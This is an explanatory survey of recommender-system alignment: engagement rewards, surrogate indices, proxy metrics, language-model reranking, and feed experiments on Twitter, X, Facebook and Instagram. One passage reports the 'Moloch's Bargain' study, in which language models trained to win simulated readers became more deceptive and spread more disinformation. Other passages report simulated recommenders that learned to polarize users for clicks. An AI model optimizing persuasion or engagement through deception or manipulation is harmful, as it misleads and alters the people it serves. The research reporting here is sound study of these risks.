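Some rewards are meant to change people. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) describes a simple model of people in a network who either cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Two cooperators earn 1 each, an exploiter paired with a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two exploiters earn nothing. People tend to copy neighbours who earn more than they do. Anyone connected to an exploiter can ask the recommender for a new contact.

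Carvalho counted these requests as engagement and the final share of cooperators as the social outcome. The two conflict because people whose neighbours all cooperate have no reason to ask for anyone new. Recommenders that Carvalho trained to maximize requests generally left few cooperators. The exception was a society of 30 people, where the best engagement maximizer left about half of them cooperating, a high share compared with the results of the simple rules Carvalho also tried. One of those rules, introducing cooperators to cooperators and exploiters to exploiters, was meant to help but produced less cooperation than introducing people at random, perhaps because the exploiters then had few cooperators to copy.

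Carvalho also let 1,000 people switch between recommenders. A recommender that suggested only cooperators started with 10% of the users and ended with just over half, and 47% of the society cooperated. When everyone used the rival recommender, only 6% did. Carvalho used the rival as a stand-in for an engagement maximizer, but it suggested people at random, so the result is weak evidence of how an aligned service would fare against a feed that is good at holding attention.

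Content writers can also learn to influence their audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personas, and each reader chose one message. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives some of the results of the second version.

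| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Type of deception | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
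| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The deception rose even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. They measured five harms in each of the two models, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and nine of the ten rates went up. Only Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell.

The most quoted figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The abstract's election figures are harder to defend because they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from the other version of the training. Qwen's vote gain in that version was 2.4 points.

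El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or the posts on real people.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can shorten a recommender's planning horizon by rewarding it only for the user's next reaction, so that it gains nothing from polarizing someone now to get clicks later. But in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that considered only the next choice still pushed tastes in the same direction as the one that planned ahead, though less strongly. Population-based training can also bring back the pursuit of later rewards, as it did in the repeated game. And some useful services need to plan ahead. A recommender for language learners should sometimes suggest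 a dull exercise today that makes a film enjoyable next year.

Penalizing a recommender for influencing someone requires a baseline for how that person would have developed anyway. If the baseline is the person's initial taste, every new interest counts as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this problem as an objection to a proposal to reward a recommender for the engagement predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, regardless of what the user does. Someone who became interested in politics independently would keep seeing little of it until the model reflected that interest.

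A random recommender lets tastes develop, but it isn't neutral either, because what it shows depends on what content is available. On a platform full of spam, the tastes counted as "natural" would be those people acquire from seeing spam. A company could instead ask users in a holdout group, who still get the old ranker, to rate what the new ranker picks for similar people, though the old ranker has shaped these users' tastes too.

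*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes an influence budget, which limits how far a person's expected preferences may move from a baseline, both in total and in any single step. It leaves the baseline open because the appropriate one depends on culture and the person's stage of development. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence preferences, and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

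This gets harder when the desired outcome is an attitude. If a platform rewards its ranker for reducing hostility and also penalizes it for moving attitudes away from the baseline, any success triggers the penalty. The platform therefore has to judge how the ranker changed people as well as how much.

Krueger and colleagues argue similarly that, in machine learning generally, a performance measure specifies only the ends, so designers also need to specify which means they allow. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to do this in training. The designers declare part of the user's mind, such as political opinions, to be a "delicate state". They then calculate the reward in a causal model in which that state develops as it would have after some default action. The recommender gets no extra reward for changing opinions, though it may still change them by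 accident.

The calculation is only as accurate as the causal model. The method also rules out too much if the goal is to reduce hostility, because any reduction requires changing people's opinions. The designers would have to permit some influences on opinion, such as accurate reports about the other party, and exclude others, such as flattering falsehoods. Deciding which to permit is an ethical and political judgment that they must make before applying the method.

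A company that scores behaviour instead of attitudes doesn't have to rely on the answers of people whose minds the ranker may have changed. It might measure whether users hold a job or talk with supporters of the other party. But clicks are behaviour too, and Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that polarized its users to get more clicks. Behaviour away from the platform is harder to produce by changing someone's taste in videos, but a ranker could still raise employment by making people anxious enough to accept the first job they are offered.

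Behaviour also doesn't show people's motives. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. For an outcome such as life satisfaction, there may be no behaviour that can replace asking people directly.

### What simulated users cannot show

In the simulations of preference change, the researchers decided in advance how users respond to what they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's opinions. If they had assumed that exposure softens opinions, showing partisans the other side's articles would have reduced the recommender's clicks. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulation. These models show what an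 optimizer can learn to do with users who are susceptible in a particular way. Measuring how susceptible real people are requires studying them directly, for example through field experiments on political attitudes.

Real users may also resist what they are shown. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. Under some conditions, the recommendations have no direct long-run effect on these people's opinions.

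Language models can play users without a hand-written rule for every response, but they introduce their own errors. Designers typically give each simulated user a set of tastes and a separate activity level that determines how long the user browses. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that highly active simulated users accepted items that didn't match their tastes to keep browsing, and that their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed. A recommender could therefore appear to satisfy people better merely because the simulation contained more active users. Kim and colleagues report that their correction reduces the problem.

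*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that simulated users resemble people more closely when they are given a realistic daily routine. It compares their choices with the results of real experiments on food recommendations. That comparison and El and Zou's test with human shoppers both concern immediate choices. Neither tests whether a simulated person's opinions would drift over several months as a real person's might.

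## Turning a slow outcome into a ranking signal

A ranker scores posts in a fraction of a second, but a fall in hostility between parties may take months to appear.

Suppose a platform asks 10,000 users in January, and again in July, how warmly they feel towards the other party. If each user views 100 posts a day, each will have seen about 18,000 by July. A user's July answer is a single number that doesn't show which of those posts mattered, and an election or a family quarrel may have influenced it too. Over the same six months, the platform logs 180 million post views and whether the user liked or skipped the post each time. A model trained only on the July answers would learn almost nothing about individual posts, and most of the posts it has to score next week don't exist yet.

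Engineers therefore need a proxy, and the hard part is showing that it tracks the outcome.

### Predicting what users would answer

One option is to add predicted survey answers to the score, as Facebook and YouTube have done. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives an unusually full account of one such system. The researchers surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries, asking how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, with five possible answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely".

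The survey appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones users had skipped, and drew 63,708 responses. People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so the researchers estimated each user's probability of answering from age, region, time on the platform and activity, and gave more weight to answers from users who were less likely to respond. For example, if very active users are four times as likely to answer as occasional ones, each occasional user's answer counts four times as much. After weighting, the averages of these characteristics differed by less than 0.1 SD. The correction can't remove differences that the company doesn't record, such as mood.

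Bakhshi and colleagues first tested whether the survey answers helped predict which users would come back the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of engagement history, the same day's activity, the user's reactions to the video, and details of the video such as its topic. They added the answers to each of three surveys in turn. The table gives the share of correct predictions and the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen returning user above one who didn't return.

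| Model | All users: correct | All users: AUC | Users with little history: correct | Users with little history: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| + "Likely to return?" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| + "Worth your time?" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| + "Matches your interests?" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Among users with little history, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. But the question asks people whether they will return, so some of its predictive power may come from habit. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a mediocre video. Such answers help predict which users will return, but they don't help choose between two videos for the same user.

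For the live ranker, a simpler model estimated the probability p of a positive answer, largely from predicted engagement and past behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues had found that the survey answers overlapped little with engagement signals, which makes the answers informative but also hard to predict from those signals.

The ranker added a fixed bonus to a video's score if p was above 0.76. If p was below 0.38, it subtracted an amount proportional to the shortfall. Videos in between kept their original score. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would deserve it, but accepted 60% for the lower one. A 14-day randomized experiment produced these statistically significant changes:

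| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
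| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

The paper labels the changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions. If the figure is a percentage, the ranker added three sessions for every 10,000, and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The fall in complaints is larger, and it is better evidence that users liked the feed more because the survey didn't cover complaints.

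Retention is a commercial outcome, because a returning user sees more advertisements. It may be a better guide to value than a click, but people also return out of habit or loneliness. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run value to users. A company could use the same system to ask a different question, such as whether a post helped someone understand the other side. The system would then predict what people say about one post, but the company would still need to find out whether a feed full of such posts changes them.

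### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. In medicine, researchers may judge a cancer drug by tumour size before they know how long patients survive. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. Their method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and everyone's early results. The second covers other people and records both their early results and the later outcome, but it doesn't have to record any treatment.

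index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the set of surrogates, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. Researchers estimate the index from the second dataset and apply it to the people in the experiment. In the simplest linear case, the estimated effect on Y is c₁ · Δ₁ + c₂ · Δ₂ + …, where Δ₁ is the treatment's effect on the first surrogate and c₁ is that surrogate's weight in predicting Y.

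The method relies on three assumptions. First, treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background. Second, people with the same background and surrogate values must have the same expected outcome in both datasets. The third and most demanding, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, so once researchers know someone's surrogate values, also knowing whether that person received the treatment wouldn't help predict the outcome.

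Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that had followed people for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. To estimate this effect without the later Riverside records, the researchers built an index from three other places, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, while assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so even early employment was a poor surrogate for later employment when observed too briefly.

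For a feed, the surrogates might be much more weakly related to the outcome. Suppose a platform wants to raise users' warmth towards the other political party, measured from 0 to 100, and uses replies exchanged with that party's supporters as its surrogate. In old data, users who exchange such replies average 40 and others average 30. The engineers then test a ranker that promotes provocative posts.

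| | Share exchanging replies | Their warmth | Warmth of the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | 20% | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| New ranker, predicted by index | 50% | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| New ranker, six months later | 50% | 28 | 30 | 29 |

The surrogate more than doubles and the index predicts a 3-point gain in warmth, but warmth falls by 3 points. Surrogacy fails because the ranker also changes the tone of the replies. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

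Measuring tone as well could correct the prediction in this case. If people in civil exchanges averaged 43 in the old data and people in hostile ones averaged 28, and all the new exchanges are hostile, the index correctly predicts 29. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. They give the example of a clickbait advertisement that raises clicks but not purchases. Measuring time spent on the seller's website would help reveal the problem.

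Adding more surrogates doesn't help if something unmeasured affects both the early and the late results. People with a lot of free time may comment more this week and still be active next year, even if commenting doesn't keep them active. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden cause can produce the paradox even when the whole effect passes through the surrogates. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to estimate long-term effects despite hidden causes, but it requires its own assumptions.

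Unlike a training course, a new ranker also keeps running indefinitely. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier work mostly used surrogates to study short treatments. If engineers measure the surrogates after two weeks, the ranker will continue to influence users afterward, and that later influence can't act through the surrogates already measured.

A company also cannot check surrogacy from the two datasets alone. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy may fail and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with a long-term effect of any size. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Someone would first have to run those studies for hostility or well-being.

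### What past experiments reveal about proxies

Large platforms have thousands of old A/B tests, so they can check which short-term changes preceded long-term ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants thought effects rarely change sign over time, and found it hard to find a better predictor of a long-term metric than the same metric measured over the short term. Across 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

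That is reassuring for a company that cares about retention, but most of the evidence concerns business metrics, and two months is a short time for political attitudes to change. Changes to content quality were also among the exceptions. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people at first refined their queries more, which would have looked like an improvement to a team that counted queries as engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

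A proxy must be both relevant and easy to detect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define its quality as the correlation between the change that an experiment measures in the proxy and the true long-term effect:

quality = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Alignment is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to another, and noise is the random error within an experiment, which shrinks as more users take part. Suppose a monthly satisfaction survey has an alignment of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as signal, while comments have an alignment of 0.5 and equal noise and signal. The survey's quality is then 0.30, and the comments' quality is 0.35. With eight times as many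 users, the survey rises to 0.64 and comments only to 0.47. A small team that can only run small experiments may therefore be right to use comments, even though the survey is the better proxy in large experiments.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 tests of an industrial recommender. One metric changed significantly in 37% of the tests, but its changes often did not match those in the long-term metric. Another changed significantly in only 6% but was more reliable when it did. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes the same trade-off between sensitivity and relevance. A combination of metrics, weighted according to the size of the test, did best in the 307 tests, with a quality of 0.30. By Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.30 means the measured change and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time. Companies usually act only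 on statistically significant changes, for which the signs should match more often.

When a company can also measure the main metric during the test, it can use both that metric and the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes a method applied at Netflix that gives the main metric more weight as the experiment becomes more informative, and less weight when the proxy is good.

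Old experiments can also mislead because of chance differences between the groups. If the treatment group happens to include a few more heavy users, it will click more this week and visit more in six months, even if the change being tested did nothing. Over many tests, these differences make clicks appear to cause visits. Sigerson and colleagues describe correcting for this by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

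Even a proxy with a good record can fail once a team optimizes for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then raises 7-day activity by sending a notification every 7 days.

For social outcomes, the main obstacle is the lack of past experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. A formula with 15 predicted reactions, like X's, would need at least 15 experiments. If each had two groups of 6,300 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, 15 experiments would require surveying 189,000 people about their hostility or well-being months after each change.

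### Learning from delayed rewards

Reinforcement learning can pass credit for a late reward back to earlier choices. The system learns to estimate the value of a user's current situation:

value now = immediate reward + γ · value of the next situation

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If people who have just watched a good tutorial tend to return the next day, the system learns that having watched one is valuable. It can then favour tutorials for other users without waiting to see whether they return.

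If γ is 0.99 per day, an outcome six months away counts for 16% of its full value, while at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. A high γ doesn't solve the shortage of data, though. Next-day return provides up to 180 rewards per user in six months, compared with one from a half-yearly survey, which helps explain why companies have used these methods mainly for retention. Bakhshi and colleagues cite large deployments, including one on a short-video service described as "billion scale". A recommender trained to maximize later rewards may also learn to change its users' tastes, as the simulated recommenders did.

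A company can shorten the delay by rewarding the system for a surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tests this idea on choosing which customers to target, with revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, the index's estimate of the average effect was indistinguishable from the one based on actual 18-month revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index-based policy and one trained on the true outcome had little statistical power. Early revenue is also part of the 18-month total, whereas a week of comments is not part of someone's life satisfaction.

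### Labelling content with language models

A weaker approach is to score content for a quality that someone believes causes the outcome, such as hostility or balance. Language models make this easy, because engineers can describe the quality in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. But the engineers are assuming the causal link, whereas a surrogate index at least uses data to estimate how its measures relate to the outcome.

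In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) replayed US adults' viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 through automated YouTube accounts and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube suggested at each step. Three language models then reordered the suggestions, using summaries of the transcripts and of the last ten videos watched. The researchers tested one prompt with instructions only to personalize the ranking, and another with added instructions to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political content.

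The table shows the probability that, in right-leaning viewing sessions, a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. A random order would give 0.50.

| Ordering | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own (same for all) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Personalization only | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Personalization with social constraints | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

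The constraints removed most of the relevance gain from the personalization prompt, but the resulting order was still about as relevant as YouTube's or slightly more so. The prompt had also asked the models to broaden the range of political views among the top ten videos, but that range was not detectably wider than YouTube's.

These figures depend on labels from GPT-4o-mini. In a test on 300 videos that people had also labeled, the model found 88% of the conspiratorial or extreme ones, but only 62% of the videos it flagged belonged in that category. The two human annotators agreed only moderately before a third person settled their differences. If a platform wrongly demoted a video because of such an uncertain label, the creator would have good reason to object.

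Once content has labels, a platform also has to decide how much of each kind to show. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjust a news recommender towards a chosen mix of categories without retraining it. When each article has one category, the rule is:

new probability ∝ (target share of category ÷ current share of category) × old probability

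If opinion pieces get 3% of recommendations and editors want 6%, the system doubles every opinion piece's probability, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The factor is the same for every reader, so a sports fan still sees more sport than other people do. A separate setting blends the old and new probabilities.

Kruse and colleagues tested the rule on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. They measured the mismatch between each reader's top ten articles and the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. When the target was based on the mix of articles editors had made available, the rule reduced the mismatch from 3.80 to 3.42 at best and slightly improved predictions of what readers would click. An older method that directly minimizes the mismatch reached 0.50. When the target was an equal share for every category, click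 predictions generally became less accurate.

This test used the newspaper's own categories as labels, but the general formula also accepts probabilities, such as a language model's estimate that an article is constructive. An editor could then set a target for constructive articles as easily as for sport. The offline data can't show how writers would adapt, a limitation shared by Milli and colleagues' test on old Facebook links.

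Both studies measured what was recommended, not how it affected people. Ghasemian and colleagues showed that an instruction can move extreme videos down a list, but nobody watched videos from the reordered lists. Field experiments that re-rank real feeds and then survey their users could test whether people become less hostile when they see fewer extreme posts.

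## Engagement ranking compared with chronological and stated-preference feeds

Rewarding a ranker for reducing hostility can work only if the order of posts affects hostility. Several research teams have tested this by comparing engagement-based ranking with simpler feeds, usually a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Another option is to rank posts by stated preference, which is what users say they want.

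A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, such as news agencies, and a stated-preference feed favours whatever people are willing to say they want. Comparing engagement ranking with either one therefore shows how two feeds differ, but not the effect of ranking compared with no ranking.

### An audit of Twitter's timeline

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranker and, at the same time, the ten newest tweets in the chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. Some people took part more than once, so there were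 1,730 completed surveys.

A preprint of the study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) includes the averages behind the main results. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

| Readers' answers | Scale | Chronological | Engagement-based | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 0 to 4 | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | 0 to 4 | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
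| Reader feels happy | 0 to 4 | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 |
| Tweet attacks the author's political opponents | 0 or 1 | 0.085 | 0.116 | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side afterwards | −2 to 2 | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | −1 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political only) | −1 to 1 | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranker selected angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological feed did. Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Both left-leaning and right-leaning readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranker's choices. Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranker to make people happier and less angry, because companies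 test their rankers for whether users come back.

The effects in SD are fractions of the spread between users' average answers about their chronological tweets, so 0.17 SD here is not comparable to 0.17 SD on a survey of affective polarization. On the five-point scale, the average feeling about the other side fell by 0.037 points, which is equivalent to one extra tweet in every 27 making the reader feel one point worse. Users gave their reactions just after reading each tweet, and the audit did not test whether those reactions lasted.

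Overall, users were only slightly more satisfied with the ranker's tweets than with those in the chronological timeline, and they valued its political tweets less. Twitter's randomized experiments had found that the engagement-based timeline made people spend more time on the platform. A team that measured only time spent would have missed that users valued the ranker's political tweets less.

The audit measured Twitter's whole system, which may not have ranked by engagement alone. Elon Musk, who owned the company, wrote 1,387 of the tweets that the ranker selected, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which he denied. The ranker selected 14 tweets from Reuters, compared with 532 in the chronological feeds, largely because news agencies post so often that they fill a chronological feed.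 The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate study, also found that Twitter's ranker selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed.

### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed and provoked less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement-based timeline. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

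The stated-preference timeline reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's 20 tweets include three attacks on Democrats and three on Republicans. If she rejects the attacks on Democrats but wants those on Republicans, the number of hostile tweets halves, but all that remain attack Republicans. The stated-preference timeline also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement-based timelines.

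Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model, this preference would belong partly to System 2, so asking users to reflect would not remove it. Stated preference may therefore be a good proxy for satisfaction but a poor one for affective polarization.

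A small change to how the ranking broke ties avoided much of this problem. The original version broke ties at random, and there were probably many of them. The average answer was about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so at least half of the answers must have been "yes", and many users would have had ten or more tweets tied at the top. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility without showing people more content from their own side. Reducing hostility did not require overriding users' wishes, because users were willing to see more tweets than the timeline could hold.

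The re-ranking could only use tweets the researchers had already collected, about half of which the engagement-based ranker had chosen. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil tweets from the other side. Nobody used the re-ranked timeline as an actual feed, so the study can't show whether people would have returned to it.

### Ranking by users' own values

People can also state general preferences instead of judging one tweet at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026; preprint 2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues re-ranked X feeds by psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1.

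A post's total is a weighted sum of its scores on different values, whereas an ordinary ranking score weights predicted reactions. If someone weights caring at 1, power at −0.5 and every other value at 0, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed a 57-question survey of their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value. Those who changed one value recognized their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one.

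Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two orderings for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The researchers conclude that current rankers do not reflect the values users want to see.

That conclusion is too strong, because a random ranking would also give a tau near zero, and any ranking that ignored engagement might. The comparison also misses any match with users' values at the earlier stage, when X's ranker selected the roughly 210 posts being sorted. The posts at the top of X's feeds mostly expressed pleasure and novelty, but without a chronological feed for comparison, that may just be what people post about. The experiments do show that people can express wishes that a ranker can act on, and that they can recognize the result.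 They don't show whether people would prefer to use such a feed for months.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether changing a feed alters people's attitudes, researchers have to assign feeds at random and allow time for attitudes to change. Academics working with Meta did this in three-month experiments that began in late September 2020, around the US presidential election.

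Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The same team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

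| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on use and exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | Less time on both platforms; more political and untrustworthy content on both; less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; fewer clicks and reactions | None detected |
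| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More content from sources on the other side; less uncivil language | None detected |

The attitudes included affective polarization in all three cases. One social outcome, knowledge of the news, did change. People whose feeds contained no reshares knew less at the end, although the researchers were unsure how far this applied beyond their sample. A platform that rewarded its ranker only for showing less untrustworthy content might have counted that experiment as a success.

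Even these large samples can miss small effects. By the formula for group size given earlier, 23,000 people split evenly would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.04 SD. Critics also dispute how closely the control group's ranker during the election matched Facebook's usual one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took an engagement-based ranker away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of introducing one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, so those in this group who were assigned the algorithmic feed had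 the algorithm switched on.

The table shows the effects in SD. The first five effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the others are.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
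| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The algorithm moved opinions on current issues to the right without making people detectably more hostile to the other party or more attached to their own. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for all attitudes combined is 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

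Gauthier and colleagues collected posts from both feeds with a browser extension. Posts averaged 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the algorithmic one. From the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the share of posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, though liberal posts were still about twice as common. The shift to the right in users' opinions is a finding about X in 2023, not about engagement-based ranking in general, because an algorithm that favoured other content might push opinions in another direction or not at all.

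Switching the algorithm on and switching it off probably have different effects partly because of the accounts people follow. Users new to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. To isolate the effect of whom people followed, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain. Among users who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher than among users who had stayed chronological. Someone who then switched the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from those accounts.

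Another explanation is that the two groups are different kinds of people. Users of the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were older and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

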